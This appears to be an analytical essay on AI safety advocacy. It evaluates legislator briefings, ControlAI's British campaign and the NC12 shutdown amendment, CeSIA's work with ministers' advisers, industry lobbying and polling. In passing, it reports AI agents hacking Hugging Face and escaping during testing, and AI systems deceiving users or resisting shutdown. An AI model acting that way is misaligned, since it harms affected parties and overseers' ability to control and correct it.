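Much of this is persuasive. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepted "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed, using a term from AI safety research to justify taking more risk. But the paper treats very different people as one group. The works it cites for the arms-race argument include an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt and another co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI, by contrast, wants to stop frontier development altogether and is not pushing generals to adopt AI faster. Armies also had their own reasons to want AI, and the Pentagon was using it on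 the battlefield before most safety groups had a policy team.

Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed the idea of AI undermining human control as speculative, which looks like a mistake now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face during a test. The incident also showed a limit of judging a system only by its intended use, since the agents did harm before anyone had deployed them. Engineers could still sensibly advise the military not to connect a system to weapons if nobody can predict how it will fail.

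Safety groups could adopt most of AI Now's recommendations without giving up their fears about superintelligence. For each military use, they could ask the Pentagon how often the system is allowed to fail and who agreed to that number. Even Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, though precise, falls short of Starr's standard, because a physicist chose it in secret, during a war, on behalf of everyone alive.

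## Does briefing legislators change what they do?

Chauncey Starr wanted the public's representatives to decide how much danger to accept from a technology. Most of those representatives have little time to learn about the dangers of AI, so safety groups send them emails, ask for meetings and hand them one-page summaries. The groups variously count it as a success when a legislator opens a link, agrees to meet, signs a statement, cosponsors a bill (publicly adds their name to it as a supporter) or votes for it. Evidence that a briefing gets legislators' attention is weak evidence that it changes their votes, because voting against the party leadership can damage a career and opening a link carries no such risk.

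### Experiments on American state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on how to win legislators' attention for AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages at random. Two messages told a story, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two were controls that gave only some background on the think tank. One message in each pair presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and the other as an ethical and social issue. Schiff and Schiff later explained that the stories included that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition.

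They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI that December. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic messages also did equally well among both Republicans and Democrats.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so the absolute effect may be small. If 5 in 100 offices engaged with the control email (an invented figure), a 34% rise would bring that to fewer than 7 in 100. The clicks may also have come from aides rather than legislators. The experiment is a poor guide to how an office would react to a warning about extinction, because it took place a year before ChatGPT appeared and its ethical messages dealt with harms such as wrongful arrest.

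Schiff and Schiff's results are more useful for deciding where to send emails. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, and in legislatures with longer sessions and more staff. Unfortunately, the part-time legislatures that responded least probably have the least information about AI.

Another experiment came much closer to actual legislation. Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, interviewed Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who had worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015 Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random, using short written summaries and about 15 minutes of discussion. The random selection let him measure how the briefings affected support for the bills.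 He estimates that they gained about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed.

Zelizer returned in 2016 to repeat the experiment and test whether the information spread. Legislators there shared offices, and their assistants sat together in a common room and talked all day. A briefing affected a legislator's office mate about 60% as much as it affected the legislator who received it.

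This is good evidence that a short conversation can change what legislators do in public. But few people oppose help for veterans, and Zelizer expected the effect to spread less on more contested issues. He also came from a group the legislators already belonged to, which isn't true of any AI safety group. Even then, having cosponsors didn't guarantee that a bill would pass. One of his bills, which would have stopped officer cadets from losing part of their college scholarships, failed because it would have cost the state perhaps half a million dollars.

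Grossmann also interviewed Christian Fong, who studied how members of Congress influence each other's votes. Fong looked at members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. The effect is larger than it sounds because these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time. A safety group with time for only ten meetings in Congress would probably do better to meet committee members whom others follow than the first ten members who reply.

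### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested briefing on a much larger scale. It plans to inform everyone with a role in democratic decisions, starting with legislators, and to ask each of them to take a public position. It started in Britain with no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to lawmakers who had never heard of it.

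Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, reports giving 140 introductory briefings by February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Of these, 126 were to politicians in person and 14 to their staff alone. The politicians included members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. An outside group in Washington would more often meet an aide, but British parliamentarians typically have only two to five staff, who have to cover every subject.

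Many of the politicians were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed them to. After one politician interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single legislator was supposed to do about the problem, she began raising practical steps earlier in the conversation. She found that a politician's party mattered less than whether they knew some computer science or had worked on problems such as the environment. She also refuses to change the message to suit a party, because politicians tell each other what they have heard. A colleague taught her to accept an MP's offer to fetch coffee, even if the queue takes up five minutes of a short meeting, because a visitor who rushes through the talking points seems to be selling something.

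At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the politician to sign a short statement. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

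When ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but the group kept the word, and more than 100 politicians from across the parties had signed by February 2026. The MPs and staffers were wrong, and MIRI can fairly cite this in defence of its own bluntness. But this doesn't show that the word helped, because ControlAI never tried the statement without it. A milder version might have attracted more signatures or attracted them sooner.

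García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to go first. The list then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Zelizer saw much the same thing between office mates. The campaign passed 100 signatures around December 2025 and reached 125 on 5 May 2026, gaining about five a month, compared with about seven a month before that. García Martínez also writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster". The signature count doesn't show that, though speeches and parliamentary questions may have increased more quickly.

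### What does a signature show?

lgonza and a co-author evaluated the campaign in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They found that ControlAI had collected its 125 signatures with more than 160 meetings and about three full-time staff working on British politicians. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The authors left out people who signed by email or before their meeting started.

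That rate isn't directly comparable with Zelizer's one in 20, though it is about ten times higher. Zelizer counted only the cosponsors he gained because of his briefings, while ControlAI has no comparison group to show how many politicians would have signed anyway. ControlAI also met only those who were willing to discuss human extinction, and they were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored its emails. Of all the lawmakers it wrote to, about one in eleven had signed by May. Since ControlAI planned to approach every lawmaker eventually, it could have contacted them in random order and compared what the early and late groups said in Parliament before the late group was contacted.

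The meetings also can't account for all the signatures. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. Many of the rest presumably came through colleagues. lgonza and the co-author credit five to ten to the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent.

The wording also matters, because the opening sentence only reports what scientists and company heads have said about extinction. A cautious MP can sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. The final request is for something the Labour government had already promised, so signing was less daring for a Labour MP than it sounds. Politicians can also sign with quite different aims. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament. She said Britain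 was "being left behind" in AI development. For her, success would mean heavy investment in British AI as well as official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

Still, a signature is more useful than a friendly meeting. Colleagues and voters can see it, and a politician who later mocked the idea would have to explain why they signed. Many members of Congress who praised MIRI's book in private would not do so publicly. The signatures also give ControlAI a list of people it can ask to do something harder, and some of them have agreed.

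### The kill switch and the ban

The next step is to get supporters to speak out. In December 2025 the Labour MP Alex Sobel made the case for regulating superintelligence to his own party in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. In one, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

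Ministers were polite but promised little. In February, Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. He also said the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

ControlAI then moved on to legislation. On 18 March 2026 Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment, New Clause 12 or NC12, would have let the government give the technology secretary "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full text. An emergency had to meet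 three conditions:

- something had compromised an important computer network;
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem;
- the problem was reasonably likely to lead to a catastrophe, such as large-scale harm to human life or severe disruption of essential services.

Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and the companies could have challenged the order in the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI". lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed British law to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security.

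For a group worried about loss of control, the clause had a large gap. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would apparently not have covered a model that escaped while a company was still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did that summer. The power would also have had little effect on models running in American data centres.

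The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Sobel asked whether the technology secretary should have a "big red button", but said he would not push NC12 to a vote, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. His Labour colleague Melanie Ward supported him and warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control. She pointed out that the Trump administration had restricted Anthropic's newest models days earlier. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already allowed the government to give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. He said this could include telling an organisation to stop using an AI model and to isolate it.

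So NC12 failed without a vote. It would almost certainly have lost one, since the government defeated all three amendments that MPs voted on, the closest by 246 votes to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Because Sobel didn't push for a vote, his Labour colleagues didn't have to choose between the amendment and their government. He also got the minister, Narayan, to say on the record that the government could order an organisation to isolate a dangerous model, but the bill already contained that power. The briefings had therefore changed what MPs discussed but not the bill itself. The bill then went to the Lords, where by mid-August Baroness Kidron had proposed an amendment to find out whether part of the bill covered chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

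On 8 September Sobel introduced a much more ambitious bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chaired the G20. The group included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

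This letter is better evidence that some legislators had changed their minds than the original statement was, because the signatories explicitly asked for a ban, which the government had never promised. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so if nearly all the signatories were among them, about three-quarters of those supporters had accepted a far more demanding request.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law in any case, because Parliament gives them so little time. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was, however, exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. Two years of briefings may have helped with that, but OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and ministers would have read about it even without ControlAI. García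 Martínez herself lists deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress among the reasons politicians became more interested.

### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures was a lot, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signing a statement on AI |
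| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backing a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Supporting a referendum on the EU |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Accepting broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | Signing letters against net-zero policies |
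| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signing an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Making a pledge as a voter |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joining parliamentary groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signing a parliamentary motion |

One comparison of campaigns concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. It recommended giving ControlAI more money as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

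The authors are not independent of ControlAI, as they acknowledge at the start. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They published their work openly so that others could criticise it, and it has many weaknesses.

The 16-month figure counts from December 2024, and Andrea (2026), who posted ControlAI's annual results on LessWrong, also starts then. But García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing politicians and asking for signatures in September 2024, and did so systematically from November. Counting from September, the campaign took about 20 months to reach 125.

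This changes the comparison with Zero Hour, which the authors consider the most similar campaign. On their figures, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45, but Zero Hour's total includes only MPs and peers. If ControlAI took 20 months to gain its 93 supporters at Westminster, it gained about 56 a year there, only a quarter more than Zero Hour. The comparison also sets ControlAI's early months against Zero Hour's average over more than five years, and a campaign may well sign up its most willing supporters first.

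The claim about resources is also doubtful. The same source estimates that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three, though Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did over a longer period.

ControlAI can fairly reply that its subject was almost unknown. When it began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. By contrast, Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched. This probably made ControlAI's job a lot harder, though how much harder could not be measured.

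The more serious weakness is that lgonza and the co-author count supporters rather than results. The Big Ask mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and within 18 months the government announced a climate bill, which became the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign's 412 MPs had only signed a motion with no legal force, which is an easier request than ControlAI's. In a similar period, ControlAI got two debates and an amendment that its sponsor didn't put to a vote. The two writers also didn't compare ControlAI with any other way of reducing AI risk, so they can't show that it is among the most cost-effective.

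They also compared access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. A campaigner might respond to this gap by targeting ministers instead of legislators.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has been repeating its British approach abroad. In Canada, a single staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. According to Andrea, this led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, whose witnesses included Andrea, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and FLI's Anthony Aguirre. That is a faster result than in Britain, and a hearing may do more than a signature because legislators have to question witnesses for an hour or more. But only ControlAI says that its briefings caused the hearings, and a committee that hears mostly from safety groups hasn't yet heard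 the best objections.

In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to meet 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices over about nine months. It therefore mostly reached aides, who draft much of the legislation but can't sign a statement on a member's behalf.

The Center for AI Policy, an American group founded in 2023, had already tried briefing Congress on a larger scale. It wanted Congress to license advanced AI and drafted a model law to do so. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It also held eight briefings on subjects such as cybersecurity and education, which reached over 150 staffers, and a demonstration day at which researchers showed Representative Bill Foster and others some of the dangers of AI. Its director estimated that the average aide could spare only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI,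 barely enough for one meeting.

The Center for AI Policy's clearest successes were three edits to draft bills. Congressional offices accepted its wording to expand the powers of a safety office, protect the financial independence of safety officials and give new authority to capable agencies. Such edits are closer to law than a signature is, but they achieve nothing unless the bills pass. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom it had endorsed as a candidate, later sent AI companies a letter about their security commitments that echoed the wording of its candidate questionnaire. But people who had worked at the group couldn't say how much difference it had made.

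The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Some causes were internal. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two members of the founding team left early after disagreements about direction. Funders were also wary of advocacy because it can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only the grant. García Martínez cites an estimate that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

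Funders may also find ControlAI's work easier to judge. A donor can watch a list of signatories grow each month, while three accepted edits after 400 meetings look like little progress, even if one edit might someday matter more than the whole list. When the Center for AI Policy shut down, its former staff knew of no other advocacy group in Washington working on a licensing law as ambitious as theirs.

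## Are ministers and their advisers a better target than legislators?

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers in Britain, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank, concentrated on ministers' advisers. In a June 2026 essay, *The Invisible Side of AI Governance*, CeSIA co-founder Charbel argued that two or three people in the French executive matter most for AI, and that talking to them is easier and a better use of time than trying to persuade a whole parliament. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker, so outsiders don't see it.

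### Three ways to run a meeting

Charbel began with a style he calls the bazooka. The visitor delivers a prepared message about the danger without spending much time on what the official needs. People do this when they believe AI is moving fast and they will get only one meeting.

He now prefers to be a "useful assistant", who finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophe. A typical memo might tell an adviser that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same language. The assistant can also suggest modest ideas. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began at the G7, sends AI companies a list of questions to answer publicly. CeSIA worked on the list and got questions added about whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

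Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the visitor's main worry. By then the visitor has become a trusted adviser and can talk frankly about losing control of AI.

A blunt first meeting is riskier in a ministry because the group has fewer other people to approach. Suppose, for illustration, that such a meeting alienates one listener in ten. A group that briefed all 650 British MPs would lose about 65 and could keep working with the rest. If only four advisers matter, the chance of alienating at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The four know each other, so offending one might lose the group all of them.

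Charbel bases this on his own experience, whereas Zelizer tested his briefings of state legislators in an experiment. The MPs who told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement about extinction were wrong, and advisers may similarly be harder to offend than Charbel fears. But trial and error is too risky for a group with only four people to talk to.

### France, Westminster and Washington

French voters elect their president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament. The EU has already passed the main law on AI, the AI Act, so French legislators have less to decide. Officials decide much of what remains, including how strictly to enforce the Act and what to do about military AI, which it doesn't cover.

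The 2023 negotiations over the AI Act support Charbel's view of where power lies in France. The French government objected that the proposed duties for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses, were too strict. France hoped the start-up Mistral would become a national champion, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The industry also had a well-connected insider in Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral and publicly attacked the same rules.

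But Charbel accepts that the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not exist without the European Parliament. A French group can concentrate on the executive partly because European legislators have already secured those rules.

International bodies have no parliament to persuade, so groups have to work with officials there. Those officials seldom hear about catastrophe. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel reports that a word search of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI found only 15 that mentioned "superintelligence". The search missed quite a few relevant submissions, since a reader who had an AI model check them found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. Even so, one more submission on the subject would be noticeable. Its effect would depend heavily on US cooperation. Charbel concedes that if the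 United States refuses to cooperate through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait.

He thinks ControlAI's approach makes sense in Westminster, where ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. British groups gained another reason not to rely on a few officials in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister without a general election and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had led on AI policy. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, lost her post and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, stepped down, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. A group that had spent two years cultivating them would have had to start again.

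Narayan was a junior minister when he answered Alex Sobel in the June debate, and he now attends cabinet. In October he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted the government to find a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). ControlAI could reasonably conclude from this that he had heard the worried MPs, though they evidently hadn't convinced him.

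Burnham himself went further on 30 November, telling a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of his exchange with Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, who asked about companies using AI to improve AI without humans involved. Burnham answered by reading from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, which warned of evidence that this was speeding up development. Byrne also pointed out that his own committee's report, published two weeks earlier, contained many of the same principles. It is hard to say whether the officials' evidence mattered more than the MPs' questioning, which required the prime minister to respond in public.

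Charbel says he has no experience of the United States, but he mentions the California state senator Scott Wiener as a legislator well worth reaching. Wiener introduced an AI safety bill in February 2024. Persuading legislators was enough to pass it but not to make it law, because the governor's office vetoed it in September 2024. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recounts that his second attempt, SB-53, became law in September 2025 after negotiations between Wiener, the AI industry, the governor's office and the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill.

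The same is true in Washington, where a president can veto a bill. But the next president can reverse an executive order, so an American group needs Congress for any policy meant to last, and probably needs an ally in the White House as well.

### Who has to believe what?

Charbel describes a policymaker's beliefs about AI in four levels.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
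| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety |
| 3 | Keeps pushing even when it is costly or lonely |

Charbel estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums haven't reached even Level 0. A commenter proposed eight levels instead, starting with people who have never heard of the risk and separating those who worry privately from those who say so in public. Charbel agreed that this was better. It would also be more useful for describing IST's respondents, many of whom expressed their worries anonymously, and ControlAI's signatories, who have gone public but mostly haven't yet suffered for it.

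Charbel reports that 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. In a later comment he gives 39, made up of 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. He places the members only at Level 0 or 1. He roughly estimates that about three have reached Level 3, and mentions Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders. In September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

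Charbel also writes that the number of members has grown from "a handful" in early 2023, doubling roughly every 5.5 months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, because five members doubling that often for 40 months would come to more than 700, more than the whole of Congress. Growth from five to 40 over that time means doubling about every 13 months. The faster rate may describe a more recent period.

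Legislators who take AGI seriously don't always worry about safety. *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies roughly 20 members of Congress as "AGI-pilled", meaning they take AGI seriously. But it describes two of them, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, as worrying only about losing a race to China. Briefing them further on how powerful AI will become could make them more eager to speed up its development.

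Charbel's estimate of how many people matter is much rougher. He thinks around 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy and around 1,000 more influence them, including staffers, ministers' advisers, think-tank specialists and leading journalists. He argues that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, so nobody can bypass the advisers. He gives no list of names and no method, and adds that a group without access to the top might need to reach 10,000 people. A small team could meet 100 people several times each, while reaching 10,000 would be closer to running a public campaign.

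He also estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that this is the main reason they aren't worried. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, disagrees. After a summit in Delhi, Ball said that people in global policy circles had heard of AGI and considered it impolite to bring up, because they saw it as an American imperialist idea. If Ball is right, another briefing from an American group could make things worse. Charbel replies that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi, and that distrust of American labs is a reason to send advocates who are independent of them.

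### How much access does industry have?

Companies have been much better than safety groups at getting into these rooms. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Google alone had ten. In a later statement, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share for 2023 at 78% rather than 87%, possibly because it had data for more of the year. AI isn't unusual in this respect. Across all subjects, 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access to the Commission represent corporate interests, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?*

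Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI by October 2023. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, or two-thirds, and civil society had about one in ten. Civil society's share was no higher than at the Commission, but it had roughly 28 meetings instead of 12. A parliament has more members to meet, so an outsider can get more meetings there even when companies get most of them.

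In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted 314 ministerial meetings about AI at DSIT between late 2024 and the end of 2025, or about five a week. They found 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined, and ControlAI had none. The two writers fairly point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence.

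Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counts 42 meetings and other contacts about AI with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. In the Scottish meetings since 2022, 63% of lobbyists argued for more AI or more data centres, and only 9% of the meetings covered the risks. These counts leave out meetings with special advisers, the political aides whom an insider would most want to meet, because British rules don't require these advisers to declare meetings with lobbyists. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that the prime minister's main business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies.

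One argument for approaching ministers is that a memo about loss of control might be the only one on that subject an adviser reads that month, while a memo about jobs would be one of many. But the adviser will hear the companies' side far more often than the safety groups', and from people who can offer investment.

Companies can also hire the advisers. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A safety group that spends years earning one adviser's trust may later find that adviser lobbying for a company.

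### Can anyone check private advice?

Charbel himself raises the objection that access to the executive depends on who holds office and may end with an election. He considers legislatures and public pressure slower but more durable. A group can reduce the risk by getting to know permanent officials as well as political appointees, though in France the appointees often make the decisions.

A commenter who works on AI in France objected that nobody corrects a bad argument in a private memo, whereas critics can point out the mistake in a published one and the group's reputation suffers. If only three or four people matter, one incompetent group could turn them all against the subject, and other groups might never learn why nobody answers their emails. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that a single badly run meeting might make other groups lose access or credibility.

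The commenter also worried about flattery. Someone who has become useful by making an adviser's life easier has a reason not to bring up anything disturbing. Charbel agrees that an insider who never explains the real danger risks becoming a sycophant. His main measure of success, how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, makes this harder to notice. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable. A think tank could therefore improve its score every year by asking for less. The commenter proposed that insiders tell officials plainly what they believe and why, so that officials trust them for being right rather than for providing political cover.

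It is also hard to tell how much credit a group deserves. The same commenter doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes for which it claimed partial credit. Charbel replied that outsiders could check its specific contributions, including amendments to the Hiroshima questions and a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines, meaning things AI must never do. He also edited his essay to make clear that CeSIA had been absent from most of the rooms where important decisions were made. But finding a sentence in an official document doesn't show who first suggested it, or whether officials would have written it anyway. Groups could help by publishing their memos after a year or two, when the advisers have moved on. Funders could also ask to see a memo before the government publishes its decision, which would at least establish that the advice came first.

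### Should more researchers become advocates?

Charbel thinks the AI safety field produces too many papers and holds too few meetings. He cites an estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy that in 2025 American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe relied largely on job titles on public websites and didn't publish the list of names, so the ratio is hard to check. He also had an interest in the result, because his group was short of money.

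Charbel would like one advocate for each researcher, or perhaps even three. If nobody new joined the field, about 73 researchers would have to switch to advocacy to reach the first ratio, and about 138 to reach the second.

Even if every researcher switched to advocacy, lobbyists working on AI would still outnumber advocates by about 14 to one. In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, reported working on AI, according to a Public Citizen report covered in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). That is 64 for each of Green-Lowe's advocates. Many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the real gap is smaller. But safety groups clearly can't match the lobbyists in number, and extra advocates would be most useful with officials whom no safety group has met. Charbel says that people often tell him an institution is "already covered" when one person gave one talk there in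 2023.

There is a good case for moving some people from writing papers to advocacy. A paper helps only if somebody takes it to an official, and advocates already have more papers than they have time to present. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. Charbel also argues that officials rarely change their minds after one conversation and need to hear the same thing from several independent people. That requires more advocates, and another paper with the same conclusion would add little.

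It is unclear whether researchers would be good at advocacy. Charbel told one commenter that it demands less skill than people assume. This may be true in a parliament with hundreds of members, but it fits poorly with his warning that one bad meeting at a ministry can do lasting harm. A sensible group might send newcomers to legislators first and leave ministers' advisers to experienced people. It could also recruit former political staff, who know how such meetings work.

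Some research makes advocacy much easier. Charbel's presentations to policymakers all use a paper on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the people they work for. When Burnham wanted to explain to MPs why AI had become urgent, he read them the AI Security Institute's assessment of the evidence. Several of IST's respondents wanted the government to have a plan for acting on warning signs, which someone would need to write. The easiest researchers to spare are probably those whose work is too abstract for an adviser to use.

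## Which messages move the public on AI risk?

Most voters will give a warning about AI a minute or two at most, while an adviser may read a whole memo about loss of control, so safety groups have to choose what to lead with when they address the public. MIRI leads with extinction, even in the title of its book. Other groups start with jobs or children and raise extinction later, if at all.

Which approach works better depends on whether a group wants to change people's opinions about AI risk, how often they think about it, or what they do about it. People who tell a pollster that AI is dangerous may never think about it otherwise, and they may not act on it, for example by phoning their representative. Campaigners often cite polls about agreement as if they also showed that people think about the issue and would act on it.

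### What do the polls show?

Americans readily agree that AI could be dangerous. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked them, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These 73% don't necessarily expect a disaster, because the question asked only what AI "could potentially" do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

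Americans are more negative than positive about AI, however pollsters ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly drawn samples, excluding opt-in polls. In Pew's survey from June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

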